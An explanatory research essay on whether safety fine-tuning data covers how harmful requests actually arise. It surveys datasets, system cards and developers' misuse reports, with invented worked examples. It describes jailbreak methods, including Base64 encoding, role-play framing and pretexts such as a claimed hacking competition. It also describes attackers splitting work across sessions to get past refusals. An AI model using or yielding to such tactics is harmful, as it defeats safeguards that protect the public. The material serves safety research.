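# Does safety fine-tuning data cover the contexts in which harmful requests arise?

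## Safety fine-tuning and what it means for data to cover a context

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Pretraining does not teach it to answer questions or to refuse any. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a purely pretrained model may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of how an assistant should behave. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

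The training examples are only a sample of the requests a model will receive. People who want help with fraud or weapons write in many languages, with or without a pretext, in a single message or over a long conversation. Some use agents, which are models that run code or send email over several steps instead of only replying in text. The question of coverage is whether the training examples resemble such requests closely enough.

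### How a model learns to refuse

In the simplest method, imitation, developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answer word by word. As Lambert explains, the request does not count towards the training signal, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. Each record has slots for the system prompt (the developer's or operator's instructions), the user's message and the assistant's answer. A safety record might contain the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the user's question "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" and the answer "I can't help with that, because drivers rely on the sign. If it is damaged or badly placed, the local roads department can replace it." The question is a mild one from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), and the answer is invented for illustration.

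Preference training adds a second, worse answer to the record. In the stop sign example, this could be a list of saws. Developers typically use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score *r*. Training raises the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. The standard formula for this probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)). If the refusal scores 2 and the list of saws scores −1, the difference is 3 and the probability is about 95%. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

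In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of requests, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader doesn't have to reward refusal itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that for GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get a fair amount.

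All of these methods need somebody to choose the requests. Lambert advises choosing prompts for instruction data that resemble the tasks the model will later face. This is harder for safety data because the developer has to guess how people with bad intentions will ask. A chosen request can still be left out of the data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates refusals automatically and keeps only those that pass a check, so a harmful prompt that never yields an acceptable refusal is dropped. The paper also identifies a gap in the coverage of harmless requests. If a dataset has many refusals about medicines, for example, but few good answers to ordinary questions about them, the model may learn to refuse the whole topic.

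### Topic and context

The topic of a request is the harm it concerns, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. Its context is everything else about it, including its wording, stated purpose, language, earlier turns, system prompt and tools. A dataset with a thousand requests in each of seven harm categories would still cover only one context if every request were a single English question that stated its aim openly. Counting the requests by topic would not reveal this gap.

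Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built a test set that preserves part of this distinction. They sorted requests both by seven harm domains and by six forms of help, including explanation, planning and troubleshooting, which gives 42 combinations. They started with unsafe prompts from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, but these were so unevenly spread across the combinations that they had a model write extra cases for the sparse ones.

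Across the models Uppaal and colleagues tested, safe behaviour was most consistent on requests for plans and procedures, and clearly less consistent on requests for explanation or troubleshooting. One reason may be that training data is full of "how do I" questions, but the experiment cannot establish this. Uppaal and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that explanations and diagnoses can reveal useful mechanisms without looking like instructions.

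Some of the context lies outside the message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the conversation as a whole may reveal harmful intent, though typically no single message does. The company also runs tests that score the actions a model takes with tools, as well as its final reply. A training set of isolated questions would contain no examples of either situation.

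### Explicit, disguised and dual-use requests

Requests can be further divided by how their wording relates to their purpose, and much of the later evidence depends on this division. "How do I steal a stop sign for my bedroom wall?" is an explicit request because it states its aim. If the same person instead writes, "I look after road signs for the county. What gets through a steel post?", the request is disguised, because the job is a fiction meant to hide the theft. "What tools cut through a steel signpost?" is dual-use, because a road worker or a thief might send it and nothing in it shows which.

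A disguised request can have exactly the same text as an honest one. They differ in the user's aim, which only the user knows, so no amount of training data can teach a model to tell them apart from the text. The model can only learn how much help is safe to give everyone who might plausibly send those words. Dataset labels have the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues assigned intent from the prompt alone and reserved "malicious" for prompts that state or strongly imply harm, so a well-disguised request would get a dual-use or even a benign label.

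"Steal" in the explicit version is a triggering cue, an openly negative word that can prompt a refusal by itself. A model trained mostly on explicit requests may come to depend on such words. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse by the older method, refused the more suspiciously phrased request and fully answered the neutral one. One pair is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates the purpose of matched pairs, which is to keep the harm the same and change only the context.

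### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues use the term mismatched generalisation for a model's failure to extend its refusals to new inputs that it can understand and act on. This happens because pretraining draws on far larger and more varied data than safety training does, so the model learns to handle inputs for which it was never taught to refuse.

Their clearest example, one of several they tested, was Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of ordinary characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in Base64, so it could not comply with harmful ones. GPT-4 could follow them, and its safeguards were weaker against harmful requests in that form. The safety data for both models may have been equally lacking in Base64 examples, but the omission mattered only for GPT-4. Coverage therefore depends on what the model can do as well as on what the dataset contains.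 A new ability, such as understanding another language or using a tool, can create a gap in coverage even when the data hasn't changed.

Some of these gaps do close. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows OpenAI's o1 model decoding a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, recognising what the user wants, and refusing. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not by themselves make refusals generalise as widely as abilities. One successful refusal does not contradict that, particularly as OpenAI also changed the training method.

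### From contexts to an overall failure rate

How much a gap matters depends on how often people use that context and how often the model fails in it:

overall failure rate = sum over contexts of (share of real harmful requests in that context × failure rate there)

The failure rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives harmful help. The numbers below are invented.

| Context | Share of real harmful requests | Failure rate | Contribution to real failures | Share of test set | Contribution to test result |
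|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, chat | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points | 95% | 1.9 points |
| Disguised, chat | 50% | 30% | 15 points | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Tool use | 30% | 40% | 12 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | **27.4%** | 100% | **3.4%** |

Every individual measurement in the test is correct, but the test gives a failure rate of 3.4% for a model that fails on 27.4% of real harmful requests. It would also mislead the developer about which failures to fix. Eliminating all failures on explicit requests would cut the test's failure rate by more than half, to 1.5%, but would lower the real rate only to 27.0%.

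Contextual coverage, the share of real harmful requests that come from contexts with similar examples in the safety data, is different from the failure rate. How similar the examples must be, and how many are enough, depends on the measure an auditor picks. If this model's safety data contained only explicit chat requests, coverage would be 20%, because four fifths of real harmful requests would come from contexts with no similar examples. The failure rate would still be 27.4%, not 80%, because in these invented figures the model refuses most of the requests its training never covered.

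Failure rates vary by context within one model, and a single harmlessness score would hide the differences. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded undesirably to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in conversations of several turns. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests.

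A model's score on a test set can also stay nearly flat while its forecast rate of violations in real use rises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, produced disallowed sexual content on about 5% of a set of deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI forecast a rate of about 0.07% of conversation turns in real use. The ratio of these two figures doesn't measure coverage, because most real turns contain no harmful request. The change between models is more informative. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to the hard prompts rose only from 94.4% to 94.8%, while the forecast rate of violations in real use rose by 40%, from 0.05% to about 0.07%.

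The forecast came from replaying real conversations up to a user's message and having the new model write the next reply, which keeps the real mix of contexts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined this method over four releases. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. The main experiments excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from outside developers' software, so they reflect only the mix of contexts in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

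### Gaps without failures, and failures without gaps

A model can behave well in a context that its safety data did not include. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when two families of attack were added to the training data. This is strong generalisation, but it may have been easy, because those two families wrap a harmful request in a template or extra characters and often leave it legible. A disguised request contains no legible harmful request for the model to recognise.

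Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found more surprising transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution, and the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. A version trained across many domains became less deceptive in its use of tools, although the training had not targeted behaviour during tool use. This version beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations and was significantly worse on three. Many of these evaluations concern honesty and cheating, so they are indirect evidence about refusals.

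Failures can also have causes that more coverage would not remove. Wei and colleagues described one such cause, which they called competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harm, and some prompts bring these aims into conflict. The model may then comply even if it has seen many similar harmful requests. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to refuse dual-use requests only when the intent is clearly bad, the model learns to answer ambiguous ones in full, and adding examples labelled by the same rule will not change that.

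Later training can also undo a refusal that the data once taught. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models then complied with harmful requests overwhelmingly. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. The information about harm remained but no longer led to a refusal, so someone who saw only the outputs could easily have blamed the compliance on missing safety data.

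Investigators can directly test whether a gap in the fine-tuning data caused a failure by adding examples from the context where it occurred, holding the rest of the training constant, and checking whether the failure rate in that context falls. A failure in a context that looks rare is not enough to show that a gap caused it.

### Training sets and evaluation sets

That test requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training. Many published audits therefore examine evaluation sets, the collections of harmful requests used to test a model after training. *Intent Laundering* (2026), for example, finds that two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely too heavily on triggering cues to represent real adversarial behaviour.

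A finding of that kind is about the test, so it gives a reason to distrust a low reported failure rate, such as the 3.4% in the invented example, but doesn't show what the model saw in training. A developer may have trained on thousands of disguised requests and then published results on a test set without any. The reverse is also possible. A gap is hardest to detect when the training set and the test set share it, because the model then scores well on every context anyone thought to include.

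## Finding out how harmful requests arise in real use

The earlier table of contexts used invented shares. To estimate the real shares, a developer needs a sample of requests that people actually sent and a way to tell which were harmful. Public chat logs provide large samples of ordinary use, but identifying the harmful requests in them depends heavily on automatic labels. For their misuse reports, developers closely investigate individual cases, though only those that somebody noticed.

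### Public chat logs

*WildChat* (2024) covers a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access in return for letting researchers record their conversations, which may have deterred people who wanted to keep their requests private. The researchers ran two classifiers over the messages, OpenAI's Moderation API and the open-source Detoxify. By the Moderation API's labels, 88.51% of toxic user turns were sexual. At the time, the API also had categories for hate, violence and self-harm, but none for fraud or hacking, so a polite request for help with a scam would probably have gone unlabelled.

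*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gathers conversations from a public website where people try out and compare chatbots. The same API flagged at least one message in 5% of them, though in some cases the only flagged message may have been the chatbot's reply, not the user's request. According to the paper, the API may miss a lot, and the true share is probably higher.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real queries to an open-source chatbot and used them to test toxicity detectors trained on existing datasets, which come mostly from social media. The detectors did poorly. One likely explanation is that someone who wants a chatbot's help has little reason to insult it, so the signs of an abusive post are often missing.

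The automatic labels in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M describe a message's content, not how openly the user stated an aim, so they can't show what share of harmful requests were explicit. Both collections also contain only plain chat, with no agents using tools.

### Shared jailbreaks and developers' own traffic

Another source is the jailbreak prompts that people post on forums and in chat groups, which are written to get round a model's refusals. A collection of these prompts shows what people publish but not how often they use it, since a prompt that appears once in the collection may have been sent to a model thousands of times or never.

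According to Fortune (2025), Google reported in January 2025 that state-linked groups had used its Gemini model for research, for example into military organisations and their networks. In fewer cases, they gave it malicious instructions or tried to get round its guardrails. One group entered several publicly available jailbreaks, hoping to obtain code. According to TechTarget, the attempts to bypass Gemini's safety controls failed, and Google saw no original or persistent ones. Jailbreak collections can therefore add useful variety to a test set, but they are a poor guide to how often each kind of harmful request occurs in real use.

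A developer can also study all its traffic while protecting users' privacy, by having a model label or summarise each conversation and showing staff only the totals. This includes people who would never agree to have their conversations made public. But the totals depend on which conversations the model labels as harmful, and it can miss the same disguised requests that a classifier misses. Auditors can send harmful requests, as the US Government Accountability Office did in covert tests, but this measures how models respond, not how often people make such requests.

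### Developers' misuse reports

The misuse reports draw on accounts that a company caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds them through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The company then chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, four of them probably of Chinese origin, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and covert influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they are notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. A count of open and disguised cases in these reports would therefore mostly reflect which cases the editors chose to include.

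In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

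The 80% figure is strong evidence that a safety dataset made only of chat questions would miss the usual setting of cyber misuse. It is not an estimate of the share of harmful requests that arrive through tools, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and a coding agent probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat. The 80% figure may also be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

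### Do people with harmful aims hide them?

People often claim that real bad actors rarely speak openly. *Intent Laundering* relies partly on this claim when it criticizes AdvBench and HarmBench for containing triggering cues, which would be less of a flaw in a test set if real attackers used them all the time.

The best evidence for the claim is what attackers do after a refusal. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a China-linked attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a hacking competition, received useful help, and began many later requests with the same story. After refusals, an Iranian group posed as a student with a final project. Google notes that the competition prompts would have been harmless from a real competitor.

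Anthropic describes other ways users have hidden their aims. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons concealed its software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. An operator of fake accounts in Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude refused.

But plenty of users in the same reports were open about what they were doing. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news named his program "fake_news_3.py" and described its output as fake news. Chinese state security staff told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Even the attacker with the competition story began by asking directly about a compromised system. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

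These sequences suggest that how often people disguise harmful requests depends partly on the model. People have no reason to invent a story if the plain request works. When a developer trains a model to refuse more explicit requests, some of the people refused will come back with disguised ones, so disguised requests will be more common than they were in logs collected before that training.

Many harmful requests are ordinary ones whose senders neither state nor disguise their purpose. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), attackers most commonly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. They don't need a false story to ask why a script fails. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whom Anthropic banned sent mundane requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These requests are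 dual-use, and their senders "rarely speak openly" only in the sense that nobody explains the purpose of an ordinary question.

Sometimes the people writing the messages have no harmful aim. A Chinese company ran Claude behind more than 20 dating apps, where it posed as over 4,700 people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, malware itself sent an open model neutrally worded requests for commands to collect a computer's details and copy its documents. Training examples in which a person types a suspicious question would not resemble either case.

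People can also spread a harmful task over several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models.

The claim that organised attackers do not speak openly holds up fairly well if it includes dual-use requests, but less well if it means that they deliberately disguise their aims. It is hard to know whether published cases understate or overstate how common disguise is. They may understate it because investigators more easily catch people who state their aims, and Anthropic says of biological misuse that open malice often marks an unsophisticated actor. But a clever disguise also makes a better case study, which may lead to overstatement.

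There is much less evidence about casual users. The high share of sexual content in WildChat suggests that they ask openly, since someone who wants an explicit story usually has to ask for one. This is weak evidence, because classifiers find open requests most easily, so the logs would look like this even if many casual users disguised what they wanted. In a broader study, Google DeepMind (2024) and its partners gathered nearly 200 media reports of misuse. The Decoder reports that most cases involved exploiting what the systems could already do rather than attacking the models. These reports are also limited as evidence, because journalists mainly see the finished fake or scam and seldom the request behind it.

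### The requests that classifiers miss

A developer can correct for missed requests if it knows how often its classifier flags each kind. In this invented example, every flag is correct:

| Kind of request | Flagged | Share that the classifier flags | Estimated total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 90 | 90% | 90 / 0.9 = 100 | 10 |
| Disguised | 30 | 30% | 30 / 0.3 = 100 | 70 |

Three quarters of the flagged requests are explicit, but only half of all harmful requests are. A developer who built training data in proportion to the flags would include three explicit examples for every disguised one, even though users send equal numbers of each. If some flags are false alarms, the developer first multiplies each flagged count by the share of those flags that are correct.

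The estimate depends heavily on the flag rate for disguised requests. If the classifier flagged only 10% of them, the same 30 flags would imply 300 disguised requests, and explicit requests would make up a quarter of the total. If the classifier never flags some form of disguise, this method can't estimate how common that form is, because zero flags are compatible with any number of requests.

Estimating the flag rates requires data other than the flags. The obvious method, reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, finds few harmful requests because they are rare. Suppose the 200 harmful requests above are in a log of 100,000 conversations, each in a different conversation. The 80 missed requests are then spread over 99,880 unflagged conversations, and someone who read 1,000 of these at random would expect to find fewer than one.

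Searching first for topics where harm is plausible is more efficient. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for searching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with filters for content, language and toxicity flag. An auditor could use it to find conversations about, say, bank security checks that the classifier did not flag. If the search returns 2,000 conversations containing 60 of the 80 missed requests, a random sample of 500 should include about 15 of them. The sample is a quarter of the results, so multiplying by four gives an estimate of 60.

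The auditor should still read some of the other 97,880 conversations, which contain the last 20 missed requests. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would be reassuring but weak evidence. At 95% confidence, it would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 290 missed requests, more than all the harmful requests in the example.

Reports from outsiders offer another check on the classifier. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner, and of one in Kenya from OpenAI. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the classifier had already flagged six of them, that would suggest it flags about 30% of such operations. This estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to notice the operations the classifier flags, which may be wrong because careless operators are easier for both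 to detect.

Reviewers need to see the full conversation around each message and, where privacy rules allow, the account's other activity. Otherwise they will label many disguised requests as harmless, and the estimated flag rate will be too high.

### Choosing, sampling and weighting

The right source depends on the product. For a general chatbot, the best starting point is the developer's own traffic, or the public logs before launch. Those logs are of little use for a coding agent. The accounts studied by Guru and colleagues are much more relevant, although they cover only cyber misuse. A developer that sells access to other companies should sample whole deployments, including the system prompt and many users' conversations, because no check of single messages would have caught the dating apps.

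The results also depend on what is counted. The 5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M is a share of conversations, the 88.51% in WildChat is a share of toxic user turns, and the 80% from Guru and colleagues is a share of accounts. The dating apps generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so this one operation could dominate a count of messages. Accounts don't correspond to individual people, since the man in Bangladesh used 29 and one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One reasonable compromise is to group requests by operation where investigators can link them, and to cap how many examples any one operation contributes.

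If a developer samples harmful requests at random, the dataset will consist mostly of the most common requests, which are often the least serious. For example, if 1,000 harmful requests include 900 for sexual content, 95 about fraud and five about weapons, a random sample of 200 would contain one weapons request on average. The developer could instead take all five weapons requests, all 95 fraud requests and 100 of the requests for sexual content, then count each of those 100 nine times when estimating overall rates.

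The developer then also weights requests by severity. If a weapons request matters 1,000 times as much as a sexual one, and a fraud request ten times as much, the weighted totals for the three groups are 5,000, 950 and 900. To compare the expected harm from different contexts, the developer multiplies each context's share of requests by its failure rate, as before, and then by its severity.

Guru and colleagues score each account from 0 to 100, which could be a starting point for measuring severity. They add up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, instead of multiplying them, so that working malware with no known victim still gets a substantial score. But the scores are meant for deciding which cases deserve attention, and they would work poorly as weights. An espionage campaign that broke into government systems in several countries scored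 100, while the average account scored 46.8, so weighting by score would make that campaign count for only about two average accounts.

It is safer to use such scores to sort requests into tiers and to set each tier's weight openly, because the weights can decide the result. In the invented example, weapons requests carry 73% of the total weight, but their share falls to 21% if the developer values them at 100 instead of 1,000.

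## What is in the safety training data that can be inspected

A developer that has estimated how harmful requests arise in real use can compare that estimate with its own training data. Outsiders can do this only with public datasets, most of which date from 2022 to 2024, when a harmful request was usually a question typed to a chatbot. Researchers still train and test new models on these datasets.

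### Requests from paid attackers

Anthropic released one of the first large sets of red-teaming conversations, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In 38,961 conversations, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make the company's models say offensive or harmful things. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the set mostly reflects their habits.

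These crowdworkers only had to get the model to say something bad and had no use for the answers, unlike a fraudster, who needs instructions that work. By Ganguli and colleagues' counts, about 70% of the attacks were on models with no safety training beyond, at most, some sample conversations to imitate. People often disguise a request only after a refusal, so these attacks were probably less disguised than attacks on a current model would be.

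Anthropic collected its harmlessness data in a similar way. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to draw out harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two at each step. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and later turns often follow an answer that was already bad. The paper suggests that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. The resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, also includes conversations about ordinary tasks. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), which still uses the dataset, reports about 160,000 samples in all.

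*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew its prompts mainly from Anthropic's red-team conversations, but kept only the first question of each. Context was added where a question was too short to make sense, yet the prompts still average under 14 words. If a red-team worker revealed a harmful aim only in the third message, the dataset omits that aim, and the opening question may look harmless. The dataset has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, but many are the same pair labelled more than once, and all of them come from 16,851 prompts. Contextual coverage depends on the number of prompts, because more answers or labels do not add new ways of asking.

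### Requests written by models

By 2024, models were writing most of the prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 44,600 prompts. Alpaca3-70B wrote 63.6% of them and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote 14.0%. The researchers wrote guidelines and sample prompts for each of 19 harm categories, then asked for three versions of each request, from minor to severe harm. They also had Alpaca3-70B lengthen prompts by adding context. This gave them some control over topic and severity, but the set was still as uneven as Uppaal and colleagues found.

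*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces WildGuardMix, a dataset for training a classifier that detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, rather than for training a chatbot. The training set has 86,759 items. Models wrote the prompts for about 87% of them, and 11% come from older datasets written by annotators. Only 1,888 items, or 2.2%, come from real chat logs, and half of those are harmless.

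Aegis 2.0 is another, newer set for training classifiers. Its potentially harmful prompts come from HH-RLHF, Do-Not-Answer (a set of questions for testing models), a collection of jailbreak prompts, and a method that uses AI to help write attacks. The jailbreak collection is probably the closest to real use, but much of the rest comes from people or models whose task was to produce attacks or test questions. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the set with sets of synthetic prompts and describes its potentially harmful prompts as coming from real-world interactions, which is generous given these sources.

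Ghosh and colleagues also found that WildGuardMix has too few examples about child sexual abuse and suicide, and they acknowledge that their own data has too few examples on some topics, including threats. The papers behind these datasets carefully count harm categories, with 14 in BeaverTails, 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF and 21 in Aegis 2.0, but they give much less information about context.

### WildJailbreak's four parts

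*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset that varies the wording of requests by design. It sorts prompts by wording (plain or adversarial, meaning that it uses jailbreak tactics) and by intent (harmful or benign). Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, point out that wording and intent are independent, since harmless creative writing can have the same odd framing as an attack.

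| Part | Items | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | "How do I steal a stop sign?" |
| Plain, benign | 50,050 | "How do I steal the show at a talent contest?" |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | "Write a scene in which an old thief teaches a beginner how to steal a stop sign." |
| Adversarial, benign | 78,706 | "Write a scene in which an old thief teaches a beginner how to steal the show at a talent contest." |

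The benign parts are meant to prevent over-refusal. Without the second row, a model could learn to refuse any prompt that contains "steal", and without the fourth it could learn to refuse any story about a thief.

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, but the adversarial tactics came from real users. The researchers took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's Moderation API had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for more, which gave 5,688 distinct tactics after the researchers merged duplicates. Models then rewrote the plain requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time. Each harmful rewrite keeps the refusal written for its plain version, so the data contains many pairs of plain and adversarial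 requests with the same answer.

*WildTeaming at Scale* also compares the selected chat-log prompts with samples from older safety training sets. The chat-log prompts averaged 6.26 tactics each, compared with 1.77 in HH-RLHF and 2.07 in Safe-RLHF, a project related to PKU-SafeRLHF. The older sets seem to contain much less adversarial wording, but some of the difference comes from selection, because the researchers had kept only chat-log prompts that got past a model's safeguards.

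The way the researchers built WildJailbreak also limits the disguises it can contain. When Ji, Hong and colleagues tested the Moderation API on their own data, it caught only 5% of unsafe question-and-answer pairs, so a tactic that makes a conversation look innocent was unlikely to enter the pool. After the rewriting, a filter removed prompts it classified as low-risk. The filter was meant to discard failed attacks, but it could also discard the best disguises, which are designed to look low-risk.

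There is also no separate subset for dual-use requests, because every prompt counts as harmful or benign. Aegis 2.0 handles these requests slightly better, because its annotators could mark an unclear case "Needs Caution".

### The sets side by side

| Set | Size | Who or what wrote the prompts | Turns | Languages | System prompts or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data (2022) | 38,961 conversations | 324 US crowdworkers | Mostly one to four | English | None described |
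| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part (2022) | Part of about 160,000 samples | Crowdworkers | Multiple | English | None described |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 16,851 prompts | Mainly Anthropic's crowdworkers | Single | English | None described |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 44,600 prompts | Models, for at least 77.6% | Single | Not stated | None described |
| WildGuardMix (2024) | About 92,000 items | Models, for about 87% of the training part | Single | Not stated | None described |
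| WildJailbreak (2024) | About 262,000 items | Models, using real users' tactics | Single | Not stated | None described |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 34,248 samples | Crowdworkers, jailbreak writers, researchers and models | Single prompts or prompt-and-answer pairs | Mainly English | None described |

The sets became more varied in wording after 2022, but they lost the longer conversations that Anthropic's workers had produced. WildJailbreak mixes tactics at random, and choosing just two of its 5,688 tactics allows about 16 million combinations. This mixing cannot restore the longer conversations because each combination produces a single message.

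The last column probably shows the most serious gap for current models, because most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused a coding agent. A developer who combined all seven sets would have several hundred thousand records, but possibly none involving a coding agent.

### What open training recipes include

Some developers publish how they trained their model as well as the model itself. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes how the developers collected direct harmful requests. They started with about 1,200 prompts, which six annotators wrote from a list of more than 120 categories, or about ten prompts per category on average. They then added public data, including 1,960 English prompts from HarmfulQA and the 10,166 entries of ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues' collection of real chatbot queries.

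Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, relied more heavily on the public sets when they trained a small Qwen model to reason about safety before answering. WildJailbreak and Aegis 2.0 supplied 700 of the 1,000 harmful prompts for the first stage of training and 1,200 of the 2,000 available for the second. The other 800 second-stage prompts came from automated attacks on the model. Those attacks could reveal weaknesses that no existing dataset covered, but only through the kinds of prompts the attack method can produce.

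Researchers also still use older datasets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* pairs HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B-Base, a fairly recent model, and a 10,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF with the much older Alpaca-7B. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) trains a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF and uses Anthropic's 2022 conversations as one of three safety tests. These are research experiments, so they do not show that commercial models depend on the same data.

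Agents have much less safety data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Microsoft that use screenshots to operate a web browser by clicking and typing. Recordings of web tasks make up 60% of the nearly two million training samples, while instruction-following and safety data together make up 2,000 to 4,000 samples, or about 0.1%.

That share can mislead, partly because each step of a task counts as a separate sample. If the average web task took 20 steps, the 1.17 million web samples would represent 58,500 tasks, while a refusal at the start of a task takes only one sample. Safety data would therefore make up a noticeably larger share if counted by task. A small amount of data can also have a large effect. In the WildJailbreak experiments, 2,000 safety items produced a significant improvement. Fara-1.5 also started from Qwen3.5, which may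 already have learned to refuse many requests.

Some of the model's caution comes from other parts of the training data. Awadallah and colleagues rejected any recording in which the agent took an irreversible step, such as making a purchase, without the user's permission. This protects users from the agent's mistakes but does little to stop a user who wants to do harm and gives permission.

The small number of samples limits how many contexts they can cover. At most 4,000 are for both instruction-following and safety, and some of the refusals have nothing to do with harm. These pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot to teach the model to decline instructions it can't carry out. The developers chose the proportions of the mix to maximise success on web tasks without losing abilities such as finding items on a screen. They do not mention refusals among the criteria.

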